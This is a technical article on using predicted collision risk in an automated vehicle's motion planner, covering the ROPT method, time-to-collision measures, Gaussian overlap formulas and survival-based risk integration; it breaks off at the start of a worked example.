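# Risk optimisation in motion planning: using predicted collision risk in a vehicle planner's cost function

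## How a car plans its next few seconds

Motion planning is the part of an automated vehicle's software that decides where the vehicle should be over the next several seconds and how fast it should get there. A risk-based planner quantifies the harm that each possible manoeuvre could lead to, then picks the one that best balances harm, travel time and comfort. One such planner is the Risk Optimization Method (ROPT), which researchers at the Honda Research Institute Europe in Offenbach, Germany, and their colleagues in Tokyo first described in 2018.

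A car is waiting at the stop line of a side road to turn right into a main road, with no traffic light. Cars pass in front of it from left to right at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and it has to find a gap. Puphal, Probst and colleagues (2023) used this turn as the first test of ROPT, in simulation, in *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins*, a 2018 conference paper that went online in 2023. Because the bend is a right angle, the car has to take it slowly and then speed up to match the traffic. With a single steady acceleration, it could use only gaps of more than 100 metres. In the simulations, the average gap taken was between 4 and 7 seconds, or 40 to 70 metres at the traffic's speed, which the researchers judged realistic.

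The waiting car is the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose movement the software plans. Its path is the line it will follow through the bend. A trajectory is that path together with the time at which the car reaches each point on it, so pulling out now and pulling out in five seconds are two trajectories on the same path. ROPT takes the path from a map and plans only the car's speed along it. Its output is a velocity profile, which gives the planned speed at each future time.

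An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why the profile matters. Suppose the ego vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to reach the main road, arriving at 5 metres per second, and another 2.5 seconds to reach 10 metres per second. In those 5 seconds, a car on the main road covers 50 metres, while the ego vehicle travels only about 19 metres along that road. If the other car began 60 metres short of the junction, it ends up roughly 25 metres behind the ego vehicle's rear bumper, but if it began 35 metres short, the two have collided.

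A planner that looked only 2 seconds ahead would miss that collision, because after 2 seconds the ego vehicle has not yet entered the main road. The number of seconds a planner looks ahead is called its prediction horizon. The 2019 version of ROPT builds its velocity profiles from four pieces of 2.5 seconds each, so a plan covers 10 seconds. Predictions about other drivers get worse with every additional second.

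To choose between pulling out now and waiting, the planner uses a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate trajectory a single number. This lets the planner compare the trajectories on one scale and look for the one with the lowest number.

### The planning cycle

ROPT repeats a short routine many times during a single turn. It starts from the latest measured position and speed of every nearby vehicle and the path each is likely to follow according to the map. From these it predicts where the other vehicles will be at each moment up to the horizon. The original version assumes that they keep their current speed.

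Next, the planner proposes velocity profiles for the ego vehicle. It always includes three: keep the present speed, brake to a stop, and accelerate to the set speed. For the car at the stop line, keeping the present speed means staying still. An optimisation routine generates the other profiles by repeatedly adjusting a profile and checking its cost. To score a profile, the planner simulates the ego vehicle's planned motion together with the predicted motion of other road users, and adds up the costs that the cost function assigns to each moment.

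The car then drives only the first small step of the lowest-cost profile before new measurements arrive and the routine starts over. *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings* (Puphal, Probst and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) describes how the program shifts the previous profile along in time and uses it as the starting point for the next search.

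Frequent replanning makes such a crude prediction tolerable. If a car on the main road slows down to let the ego vehicle in, the constant-speed assumption was wrong, but the ego vehicle then measures the lower speed and can use the larger gap in its next plan. An earlier Honda design, described in *The Foresighted Driver* (Eggert, Klingelschmitt and Damerow, 2015), relied on replanning more explicitly. It planned an efficient trajectory weighted towards the most likely course of events, then attached an escape manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, at the latest point where it would still work. Because the car keeps replanning, it normally never reaches the escape manoeuvre.

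Replanning does not correct every error. Müller's doctoral thesis, *Severity Estimation for Risk-based Motion Planning* (2023), written with the Honda institute, divides a planner into prediction, evaluation and decision, and describes what happens when one of them is wrong. A wrong prediction can miss a coming collision, so the planner assigns a low cost to a dangerous plan. The same happens when the predictions are correct but the costs are set too low. If the costs are set too high, the car drives too cautiously, and in the worst case two vehicles wait for each other indefinitely.

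### Risk as probability times severity

Risk here means the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity, which is the harm expected if the accident occurs. In everyday speech, "risk" means only the probability. Müller takes the definition used here from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. For example, a 1% chance of 20,000 euros of damage is a risk of 200 euros, and so is a 10% chance of 2,000 euros of damage.

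Müller found that most planners use only one of the two factors in risk, the probability of a collision or its severity. Some compute a probability and treat any contact as fatal, so a bump at walking pace counts the same as a side impact at full speed. These planners can be overcautious when a collision would do little harm and misjudge situations where it would do a lot. Others estimate severity in detail, but only once a crash is unavoidable and the planner can only soften it. Such moments are rare and usually follow from earlier bad decisions.

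Some of the Honda papers deliberately make the same simplification. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (Eggert and Puphal, 2023), which presents work from 2017 and 2018, leaves out severity and measures risk as a probability between 0 and 1. A risk of 0.7 in that paper means a 70% chance of an accident, regardless of how much the damage would cost. ROPT itself multiplies probability by severity.

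The cost function also includes travel time and comfort, because a car that minimised only risk would stay at the stop line.

### Time headway and time-to-collision

Production cars already use two much simpler measures of danger. One is time headway, the time a following car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead. At 15 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the headway is 2 seconds, which is the recommended value on US highways. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set distance from the one in front, works with headways between 1 and 3 seconds. People take about one second to react, so a longer headway leaves some time to brake if the car ahead stops suddenly.

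Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and TTC is 6 seconds. Collision mitigation systems commonly warn at a TTC between 1 and 5 seconds.

In the same scene, headway is 2 seconds and TTC is 6. Both measure the time until a follower holding its speed would hit the car ahead. Headway is calculated as if the car ahead stops abruptly, and TTC as if it keeps its current speed. Headway is therefore more pessimistic whenever the car ahead is moving forward.

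TTC gives no usable value when the gap is not closing. If a car follows 5 metres behind another and both travel at 25 metres per second, the headway is 0.2 seconds, which most people would call dangerous, but there is no TTC because the closing speed is zero. Headway also has a limitation. It cannot be used when the follower is standing still, because its formula divides by the follower's speed.

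Puphal, Probst and Eggert (2023) found both problems in recorded traffic in their 2019 study, *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*. They used camera data from Lankershim Boulevard, a busy American road with several intersections, where about 1,000 vehicles passed in 15 minutes. They sorted each measure's readings into four levels of danger, with the same number of readings per level. Headway identified tailgating on the fast stretches, and TTC identified cars closing quickly on an intersection. But TTC had too few meaningful values to fill all four levels. Its third level stretched from 5.76 seconds to infinity, and its fourth contained arbitrary driving. Headway could not rate cars near standstill, and vehicles in this traffic stood still more than a quarter of the time. Because the recordings contain no accidents, they can show which situations each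 measure flags, but not which measure best predicts a crash.

Time-to-collision (TTC) has a more basic problem for the car at the stop line. Eggert and Puphal point out that it works only when one vehicle follows another along the same line, and that it assumes a collision will happen. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 metres per second, one 40 metres away from it and the other 50. The first reaches it after 4 seconds and the second after 5. They don't collide, so they have no TTC, but after 4.5 seconds their centres are only about 7 metres apart, and they would crash if the first driver hesitated for a second.

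One fix is to record both the time of closest approach and the distance at that moment, here 4.5 seconds and 7 metres. Eggert and Puphal use this pair to build a risk measure, the time-to-closest-encounter, which reduces to ordinary TTC when one car follows another. Other variants include the time left to brake, the time left to steer, and the time between one car leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. Each suits a particular kind of encounter. None of them measures how bad the crash would be, and a planner that has to compare a tight gap in traffic with a fast bend needs one measure that covers both.

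### Where risk optimisation came from

The Honda work began with driver assistance, years before ROPT. By the early 2010s manufacturers had separate functions for forward collision warning, emergency braking, traffic jams and crossing traffic, each developed and tested for its own narrow purpose. Eggert and colleagues argued that this approach would not extend to situations such as overtaking on a motorway among several other cars or turning left across a busy junction. Proving a system safe by counting accidents was also far too expensive, because there was only one fatal accident per 127 million kilometres, a figure they took from earlier work. They wanted a quantity that any function could use in any situation, and that engineers could measure even during uneventful driving.

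Eggert (2014) had set out the theory a year earlier in *Predictive risk estimation for intelligent ADAS functions* (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). Measures like time to collision (TTC) were rules of thumb, so he started instead from the survival function, the probability that a vehicle gets through the coming seconds without an accident. He showed that TTC-based risk follows from it as a special case. The same reasoning covered near passes, intersection entrances and narrow curves.

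That gave a way to judge how dangerous a situation was, but it did not yet tell the ego vehicle what to do. At the same conference, in October 2014, Damerow and Eggert (2014), in *Predictive risk maps*, varied the ego vehicle's possible behaviour, computed the future risk of each variant, and mapped the results so that a planner can search for a safe way through.

In the summer of 2015, *The Foresighted Driver Model* (Eggert, Damerow and Klingelschmitt, 2015) introduced a planner that needed less searching. It combines predicted risk with utility, meaning progress towards the destination. According to Müller, the model borrows its utility terms from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another in traffic simulations. It handles car-following and intersections, and it slows down when an oncoming car passes close by. Damerow and Eggert published a more thorough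 alternative the same year, which searches by building a tree of possible speeds across a risk map.

Neither the Foresighted Driver Model nor the tree search fully suited the car at the stop line, which faces the bend, the car it will follow and the car coming up behind, all within a few seconds. Puphal and colleagues report that the Foresighted Driver Model would get stuck on the risk from the bend, and that the tree search was hard to restrict to simple, specific manoeuvres. In 2018 they proposed ROPT instead, which describes a velocity profile by a few numbers and adjusts them until the cost stops falling.

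The first version of ROPT did not account for traffic rules, which its authors acknowledged. Earlier planners had usually handled right of way with state machines, which switch between driving modes under fixed conditions. These work well in normal traffic, but in critical moments they can produce abrupt reactions that serve only safety and hold up everyone else. In the 2019 extension, Puphal and colleagues instead built the rules into the prediction, so that the program predicts different behaviour for a car that has priority than for one that must yield.

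In *Risk estimation for driving support and behavior planning in intelligent vehicles*, Eggert (2018) described the whole effort as work towards a theory of risk for every driving situation. Much of the work since then has returned to helping human drivers. In *Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps*, Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2021) used risk maps to warn drivers who have to leave their lane. The doctoral thesis *Driving Risk Models for Predicting, Planning and Warning* (Puphal, 2021) brings together the risk model, the planner and the warnings. The planner's results in the thesis come from simulation, while the warning systems ran online with different car sensors at several test locations. In *Reducing Warning Errors in Driver Support with Personalized Risk Maps*, Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2024) fitted the maps to individual drivers.

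## The chance of a collision at one future moment

ROPT scores a velocity profile one future moment at a time. For the moment t + s, which is s seconds after the present moment t, the planner has one predicted position for the ego vehicle and each other car. These predictions won't be exact, because drivers speed up, slow down and drift within their lanes. So ROPT replaces each predicted point with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), which is highest at that point and falls off with distance from it. The more the bell curves of two cars overlap, the higher the collision score for that moment. Puphal and colleagues call this the Gaussian method.

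### An ellipse for each car

Seen from above, the bell curve is an ellipse. Its size in each direction is one standard deviation, and in any one direction the true position is within two standard deviations of the prediction about 95% of the time. ROPT makes the ellipse longer along the path than across it, because a driver who stays in lane can easily be several metres ahead of or behind the predicted point but can hardly be more than a metre to the side.

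The ellipse gets longer as the prediction reaches further ahead. For each step of Δs seconds, ROPT adds c × v × Δs to the standard deviation along the path, where v is the car's speed and c is a constant that expresses how far off the predicted speed may be. At a steady speed, the standard deviation after s seconds is

σ(s) = σ₀ + c × v × s

where σ₀ is the uncertainty of the position measured now. In their 2019 traffic study, Puphal and colleagues set c to 0.1 and σ₀ to about 0.67 metres, so that six standard deviations make 4 metres, the average length of a vehicle. A car at 10 metres per second then has a standard deviation of 1.7 metres after one second and 5.7 metres after five. A car that stands still stays at 0.67 metres.

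An older model by Eggert and Puphal ignored speed. It treated the position error as a random drift, like that of a particle diffusing in a liquid, so the standard deviation grew with the square root of time. Puphal and colleagues report that this model misjudged the uncertainty below 5 and above 15 metres per second. For the car at the stop line, the ellipse would spread into the main road while the car stood still, and the planner would calculate a collision risk for every car that drove past.

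The ellipse needs a further correction on bends, because the ends of a long, straight ellipse stick out into the opposite lane. The 2019 version splits it into a chain of smaller bell curves that follows the path, weighted so that their total stays close to the original. An oncoming car in its own lane then no longer raises the risk. *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) still uses two-dimensional bell curves that grow with prediction time.

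### The overlap formula

Each ellipse's axes run along and across its car's direction of travel, so ROPT has to convert two ellipses to the same map coordinates before comparing them. It stores each ellipse as a covariance matrix, a two-by-two table. In the car's own axes, the table has the squares of the two standard deviations on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To rotate the ellipse by the car's heading α, ROPT computes R Σ Rᵀ, where Σ is the table and R is the rotation matrix, with cos α and −sin α in its first row and sin α and cos α in its second. For a car with standard deviations of 2 metres along its path and 0.5 metres across it, the diagonal is 4 and 0.25 if the car drives east, and 0.25 and 4 if it drives north.

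Next, ROPT multiplies the two bell curves at every point of the map and adds up the products. A product is large only where both cars are likely to be. Conveniently, the sum has an exact formula, so the planner doesn't need to go through the points one by one:

P = 1/√|2π(Σ₁ + Σ₂)| × exp(−½ (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the predicted positions of the ego vehicle and the other car, each a column of two coordinates, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices after rotation. The vertical bars stand for the determinant, which measures the area of the combined ellipse. The raised T turns a column into a row, the raised −1 stands for the inverse matrix, and exp is the exponential function. In the 2018 paper, P appears as P_coll(s; t, Δt), the probability of a collision during an interval of length Δt around the moment t + s, although Δt does not appear on the right-hand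 side.

The exponential part depends on the distance between the two predictions, measured in units of their combined uncertainty. It equals 1 when the predictions coincide and shrinks quickly as they move apart. Because the formula takes direction into account, it can give a normal pass a much lower score than a dangerous one. Suppose two oncoming cars are level with each other in neighbouring lanes, with 3.5 metres between their centres, and each has the standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 metres used above. If their ellipses were circles of the same area, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in every direction, the score would be almost 10,000 times higher. Puphal and colleagues point out that if direction is ignored, such a pass gets the same high risk as two cars crossing closely at right angles.

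The first part of the formula is the height of the peak, which falls as the ellipses grow. If all the standard deviations double, the peak drops to a quarter of its height. Eggert and Puphal note that a predicted collision therefore counts for less the further ahead it lies. This makes some sense, since the cars may well end up elsewhere. But when the planner predicts that two cars will be in the same place, a poor sensor also lowers the score, because it makes the cars' current positions less certain.

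### Density and probability

This formula gives a probability density, in units of one per square metre, although Puphal and colleagues call it a collision probability. The formula treats each car as a point, and the chance that two points coincide exactly is zero. Integrating the density over all the relative positions in which the cars' actual shapes would touch or overlap gives the collision probability.

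For example, two cars might have the same heading and the same predicted position. Each is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and its position has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it. The combined variances are 4 + 4 = 8 along the road and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 across it, so the formula gives 1/(2π × √(8 × 0.5)), or about 0.08 per square metre. The cars overlap whenever their centres are less than 4.5 metres apart along the road and less than 1.8 metres apart across it. These relative positions fill a rectangle of 9 by 3.6 metres, or 32.4 square metres.

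The density falls off steeply from the middle of the rectangle towards its edges, so it has to be integrated over the rectangle. This gives a probability of 0.89 for the overlap along the road and 0.99 for the overlap across it, and their product is 0.88. Multiplying the density in the middle by the rectangle's area (0.08 × 32.4) would give 2.6, which is impossible for a probability.

The error can also go the other way. The table adds two scenes with the same cars and the same uncertainties.

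| Predicted scene | Density per m² | Density × 32.4 m² | Integrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 0.080 | 2.6 | 0.88 |
| Side by side, centres 2.5 m apart | 0.00015 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| One behind the other, centres 10 m apart | 0.00015 | 0.005 | 0.026 |

In the second scene, the sides of the two cars are 0.7 metres apart. The shortcut gives a 0.5% chance of contact, but the actual chance is 14%.

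Du Toit and Burdick proposed the same multiplication for spherical objects, and *Efficient Probabilistic Collision Detection for Non-Convex Shapes* (2016) notes that the result can be above or below the exact probability. Park and colleagues instead used the highest density anywhere in the overlap region, so that the estimate can never be too low. For the rectangle in the side-by-side scene, that rule gives 1.6, which is a valid upper bound but a useless one, since no probability can exceed 1.

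Using the density as a relative score causes few problems when the scenes are similar. If the ego vehicle is following another car, a longer gap means both a lower density and a lower probability, so the planner ranks the gaps in the same order whichever it uses. Engineers can also partly correct a wrong scale when they set the cost of damage. The Lankershim Boulevard study by Puphal and colleagues relied mainly on such a ranking.

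Using the density to compare different kinds of scene is more likely to mislead. The last two rows of the table have the same density, yet contact is more than five times as likely when the cars are side by side as when one is behind the other. The density is also not a chance of collision, so it should not be reported as one or checked against a limit such as 1%. Eggert and Puphal are more careful on this point than the ROPT paper. They say only that the probability is proportional to the overlap, and then replace the first part of the formula with an expression that equals 1 when s is zero, so an imminent collision gets the maximum score of 1. This fixes the top of the scale, but the formula still treats the cars as points.

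### Covering cars with circles

For real cars, the planner has to integrate over every relative position and heading at which the two outlines overlap. It usually does this by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing thousands of random positions and headings from the bell curves and counting the share in which the cars collide. This works for any shape, but it is slow and gives a slightly different answer each time. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

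Representing each car as a circle simplifies the geometry, because two circles overlap when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, whichever way the cars are facing. The collision probability is then the integral of the bell curve for the relative position over a disc with that combined radius. *MoCCA* (2026) starts from this calculation. If each circle encloses its whole car, the estimate cannot be too low. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) gets an upper bound this way, after adding the two covariance matrices as ROPT does.

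A single circle covers a lot of empty space around the car, though. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide needs a circle with a radius of 2.46 metres. Two such circles overlap whenever the cars' centres are within 4.9 metres of each other, so passing ordinary oncoming traffic in the next lane would count as a collision.

Rectangles fit the shape of a car better. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) represents the other car by its four corners and its centre, computes the chance that each point lies inside the ego vehicle's rectangle, and combines the five chances as if they were independent. The result can be too high or too low, because the points move together as parts of one rigid car, and because two cars can touch without any of the five points being inside the ego vehicle's rectangle.

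*Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2025) also uses circles but places several along the centre line of each car. Three circles with a radius of 1.25 metres cover the car in the example above. Two cars side by side then count as touching when their centres are 2.5 metres apart, although they actually touch at 2 metres.

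The method treats the other car's position and heading as uncertain. For each position, it calculates the ranges of headings at which any circle of one car touches any circle of the other. It merges overlapping ranges so that no heading counts twice, then uses an exact formula to calculate the probability that the heading falls within them. It adds up the results over a 20 by 20 grid of positions. The ranges depend only on the sizes of the cars, so the program can compute them once, before driving starts.

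The circles contain the rectangles, so they collide whenever the rectangles do, and the estimate therefore never falls below the true probability. This guarantee holds for the exact integral, which the program only approximates on its grid, to about three digits. It also assumes that the predicted bell curves are correct, so it doesn't apply if the other driver does something the prediction rules out.

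Tolksdorf and colleagues treated Monte Carlo results with a million samples as the true collision probability. They simulated a collision at an intersection, a near miss at an intersection and two oncoming cars passing each other. Two circles per car were accurate enough at the intersection. For the oncoming cars, using three circles instead of two changed the estimate by up to ten percentage points. A fourth circle made little difference in any scene. Monte Carlo with 10,000 samples took about 23 times as long as the three-circle method.

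They also tested the estimate in a planner that had to overtake a slow car while keeping the collision probability below 20% at every step. With 1,000 Monte Carlo samples, the planner produced a different manoeuvre in each of eight identical runs, and in four of them it reached a point where it could find no permissible plan. With three circles, it overtook smoothly at all three levels of uncertainty tested. The comparison slightly disadvantages Monte Carlo, because estimates from 10,000 samples would have fluctuated less, but the 1,000-sample version already took about twice as long as the three-circle method. A 20% limit is also far too high for a real road, and a realistic limit would require accurate estimates of much smaller probabilities.

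### Estimating probability and severity together

The circles that touch indicate roughly which parts of the cars collide. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate probability and severity in one calculation. Each pair of circles has its own severity formula, based on the masses and speeds of the cars, and the method treats the other car's speed as a further uncertain quantity. Where several pairs touch at once, it averages their severities. ROPT's damage term, by contrast, depends on the cars' relative velocity but not on which part is hit.

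The researchers simulated five collisions. In three of them, a car drove at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) into the side of a stationary ego vehicle. The peak risk, in weighted units of energy, was 121,000 for a hit at the driver's door, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear. These differences largely reflect the weights the researchers chose, which were 20 for front-to-side contact, 5 for front-to-front and 1 for everything else. The test therefore shows that the method assigns different risks to different crashes, but not that those risks match real injuries.

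The speed formula looks doubtful too. It adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on crash and subtracts one from the other for a rear-end crash. At the tested speeds of 15 and 5 metres per second, this gives 250 for head-on and 200 for rear-end, before weighting. But the energy lost when two cars crash and stick together depends on the square of their closing speed, which gives 400 and 100. The formula would be easy to replace, since the method accepts any severity function.

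Adding severity takes almost no extra time. On a laptop, one risk estimate took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per car and 0.43 with three, of which severity took at most 0.008 milliseconds. The preparation before driving took 1.6 seconds with two circles and 6.5 with three. Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that this is fast enough for planning in real time, but whether it is depends on how many estimates the planner needs. A 10-second plan in steps of 0.1 seconds needs 100 estimates for each other car, which take 43 milliseconds with three circles. A planner that tried 100 such plans one after another would take more than four seconds. ROPT's formula needs only a few multiplications and one exponential, which explains much of its appeal.

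### Smooth risk for gradient-based solvers

Many planners search for a good trajectory by calculating the gradient of the cost and moving in the direction in which the cost falls. This requires a smooth cost. ROPT's bell curves are smooth, and its search doesn't use gradients. But more detailed predictions of where a car could be often have flat areas, sudden jumps and narrow corridors, where a gradient-based solver can get stuck.

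In *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, Steppich and Gerdts (2026) replaced such a prediction with a smooth surface built from B-splines, short polynomial pieces that join without kinks. The fitting procedure balances closeness to the original prediction against steepness and curvature. The planner integrates the surface over a disc around the ego vehicle to allow for the size of the cars. When there are several other cars, it adds up their surfaces and treats the total as an expected number of collisions, which, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1.

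In the test, the ego vehicle had to cross the paths of two other cars and reach a point 60 metres away within 5 seconds, from slightly different starting positions. With the surface that fitted the original prediction most closely, the solver needed 75 iterations on average. With the smoothest surface, it needed 45 iterations and half the computing time. With a compromise between the two, it needed 54 iterations and a third less time than with the closest fit.

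The effect of the smoothing on safety is less clear. The median final cost, which consists mostly of risk, rose from 0.00013 with the closest fit to 0.0012 with the compromise and 0.0019 with the smoothest surface. Because the solver measured each cost on a different surface, these figures don't show whether the smoothing made the trajectories more dangerous. Steppich and Gerdts considered requiring the smooth surface to lie on or above the original everywhere, but decided against it because the car might become too cautious. Their estimate can therefore be too low in places, which Tolksdorf and colleagues set out to prevent.

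### Losing grip in a bend

A car can also have an accident on its own by taking a bend too fast. ROPT includes this as its second hazard, which keeps the car at the stop line from accelerating hard through its right-angle turn. The hazard depends on lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration that holds a car on a curved path. It equals κ × v², where v is the speed and κ is the curvature of the path, or one divided by the radius of the bend. At 5 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 10 metres, lateral acceleration is 2.5 metres per second squared, and at twice the speed it is four times as large.

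The 2018 paper prints this formula as the square root of κ × v. That must be a mistake, because the result would not have the units of acceleration. It also conflicts with another formula in the paper, which Puphal and colleagues use for the highest speed in a bend. Rearranging that formula gives κ × v².

ROPT compares the lateral acceleration a with the largest value the car can sustain, a_max, and turns the remaining margin into a score with another bell curve:

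P_curv = 1/√(2πσ²) × exp(−max(a_max − |a|, 0)² / (2σ²))

Here σ sets how close to the limit the car must be before the score rises noticeably. Above the limit, the margin counts as zero, so the score stays at its peak.

This is again the height of a bell curve, not a probability. If the true lateral acceleration is uncertain, with standard deviation σ, the probability of losing grip is the chance that the acceleration exceeds the limit. The table compares the curve's height with this probability for a bend with a radius of 10 metres, using invented values of 5 m/s² for the limit and 1 m/s² for σ.

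| Speed (m/s) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | ROPT's score | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Up to the limit, both columns rise steeply with speed, so the score slows the car before the bend. Beyond the limit, the score no longer distinguishes between driving slightly too fast and much too fast. Its peak also depends on σ. With a σ of 0.1, the score at the limit would be 4.

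For each moment, ROPT adds the collision score to the curve score and divides the sum by the length of the time step to get an event rate. The collision score is a density per square metre and the curve score is a density per unit of acceleration, so their sum has no natural scale. The weight of a tight gap relative to a fast bend depends on the uncertainties that the engineers choose and the damage they assign to each kind of accident.

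## Adding up risk over the predicted future

Every plan has a collision score for each predicted moment. To compare plans, such as pulling out now and waiting, the planner has to combine each plan's scores into one number. The most useful number would be the chance of an accident at any time during the plan. The scores alone don't determine that chance, because it also depends on whether the collisions at different moments occur in the same possible futures.

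### Taking the maximum or the sum

Suppose the ego vehicle drives beside another car for one second, and at each moment there is a 10% chance that the two overlap. If all of the uncertainty is about one thing, such as whether the other driver has drifted across the lane marking, then the same 10% of possible futures contain a collision at every moment, and the chance of an accident is 10%. Taking the highest risk at any time step gives this correct answer, but adding up the risks gives 100% with ten time steps, and 1,000% when dividing the same second into a hundred.

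Suppose the ego vehicle passes five side roads, and at each one a waiting car has a 2% chance of pulling out and hitting it. These risks are independent, so the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Adding the five risks gives 10%, which is almost right, while taking the maximum gives only 2%.

Müller found both the sum and the maximum in existing planners. Taking the maximum is fast and works well when the predictions are precise. When they are vague, the risk from a single danger is spread over many moments, and the maximum badly underestimates it. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, also reject the sum, because integrating a probability over time gives a quantity in seconds, which cannot be a probability.

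Some planners instead treat each moment as independent, multiply the probabilities of having no collision, and subtract the result from 1. For the two cars side by side, this gives 65% with ten steps and more than 99.9% with a hundred. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone describe the general problem in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015). As the planner checks more and more points along a path, the sum grows without limit and the estimate from multiplying approaches 1, whatever the true probability is.

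### The survival function

To avoid counting the same collision again at every step, the planner needs the chance of a new collision at each moment. Altendorfer and Wilkmann, of the car parts supplier ZF, simulated 3 million ways a scene could continue after another car was placed 10 metres ahead of a car with a radar sensor. They recorded only when the other car first crossed the outline of the radar car, so each simulated future counted at most once. They sorted the crossings into intervals of 0.05 seconds to get a collision probability per second. Over 6 seconds, this added up to a collision probability of more than 60%.

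The same scene showed that overlap scores also peak too late. Two cars that overlap at a given moment must have touched earlier, when there might still have been time to brake. The score also misses any future in which the other car has, by that moment, passed through the ego vehicle's outline and out again.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, handles this with an event rate. The event rate is the expected number of events per second at a given future moment, provided none has happened yet. If 100 of 1,000 possible futures end in an accident during the first second and 90 during the next, the event rate is about 0.1 per second in both seconds, because the 90 come from the 900 futures that were left.

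The survival function S(s) is the probability that no event has happened up to s seconds from now. Eggert and Puphal derive it from a very short time step Δt. If the event rate is λ(s), the chance of an event during the step is λ(s) × Δt. To reach the end of the step, the car has to survive until s and then survive the step as well:

S(s + Δt) = S(s) × (1 − λ(s) Δt)

So S changes by −λ(s) × S(s) × Δt in each step. As the steps shrink, this becomes a differential equation. At the start nothing has happened yet, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is

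S(s) = exp(−∫₀ˢ λ(u) du)

With a constant event rate of 0.1 per second, the chance of surviving is 90% for one second and 37% for ten.

The integral inside the exponential is the expected number of events. Steppich and Gerdts use such an expected number as their risk measure, although they note that the probability of staying collision-free is easier to interpret. When the risk is small, the expected number of collisions nearly equals the probability of at least one. An expected 0.05 collisions means a 4.9% probability, but an expected 2 collisions means 86%.

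Event rates for different dangers can be added. If two dangers have rates λ₁ and λ₂, the chance of surviving both for one short step is (1 − λ₁Δt)(1 − λ₂Δt). This expands to 1 − (λ₁ + λ₂)Δt plus a term in Δt², which vanishes as the step shrinks. ROPT can therefore add the rate for each car to the rate for losing grip in a bend, and engineers can include a new hazard without rewriting the rest.

### Critical events and escapes

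The total event rate in ROPT also includes something that isn't an accident:

λ(s) = λ₀ + λ_coll(s) + λ_curv(s)

The last two terms are the critical event rates, for collisions and for losing grip. The first is the escape rate, a constant rate at which the predicted future is assumed to become invalid, for instance because someone brakes or steers away. An escape ends the predicted future without any harm. (The Honda papers write all these rates as τ⁻¹, one divided by the average time between events.)

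The chance that the first event happens during a short step at time s is λ(s) × S(s) × Δt. To get the chance of an accident, the planner counts only the critical part of λ and adds it up over the whole future:

P = ∫₀^∞ (λ_coll(s) + λ_curv(s)) S(s) ds

S still contains the escape rate, so a predicted accident counts only to the extent that neither an accident nor an escape has happened before it. ROPT multiplies each critical rate by the severity of that kind of accident, D, before adding up. The result is the integral risk:

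R = ∫₀^∞ (λ_coll(s) D_coll(s) + λ_curv(s) D_curv(s)) S(s) ds

Eggert and Puphal check that P behaves sensibly at both extremes. As long as the escape rate is above zero, every predicted future eventually ends in either an escape or an accident. The probability of an accident is therefore 1 minus the probability of an escape:

P = 1 − λ₀ ∫₀^∞ S(s) ds

If there are no critical events, S(s) is exp(−λ₀s), its integral is 1/λ₀, and P is 0. If a collision is certain and imminent, the critical rate is very high from the start, so S drops to zero almost at once and P approaches 1. For a constant critical rate λ_c, P is λ_c/(λ_c + λ₀). With an escape rate λ₀ of 0.5 per second, a critical rate of 2 per second gives a P of 0.8, and a rate of 200 per second gives 0.998.

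ROPT's collision score does not reach the upper extreme, because the bell-curve formula has a finite peak. For two cars predicted at exactly the same position, with the uncertainties used in the earlier example, the formula gives a density of 0.08. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, this becomes a rate of 0.8 per second, so P could not exceed 0.62 even if the cars stayed there forever. Eggert and Puphal mostly avoid this problem in their own model by scaling the rate so that the chance of an event within one step approaches 1 at contact.

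The survival function also reduces the weight of everything after a likely accident. This is correct if the first accident ends the drive. But if a light bump is 90% likely after 2 seconds, a severe crash after 4 seconds can count for at most a tenth of its severity, even if the bump causes it. Müller therefore adds the predicted cost of later crashes to the severity of the first one.

### An example with a one-second danger

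Suppose the ego vehicle crosses another car's path during one second of the plan, when the collision rate is 2 per second. The collision rate is zero before and after that second. The escape rate is 0.5 per second throughout.

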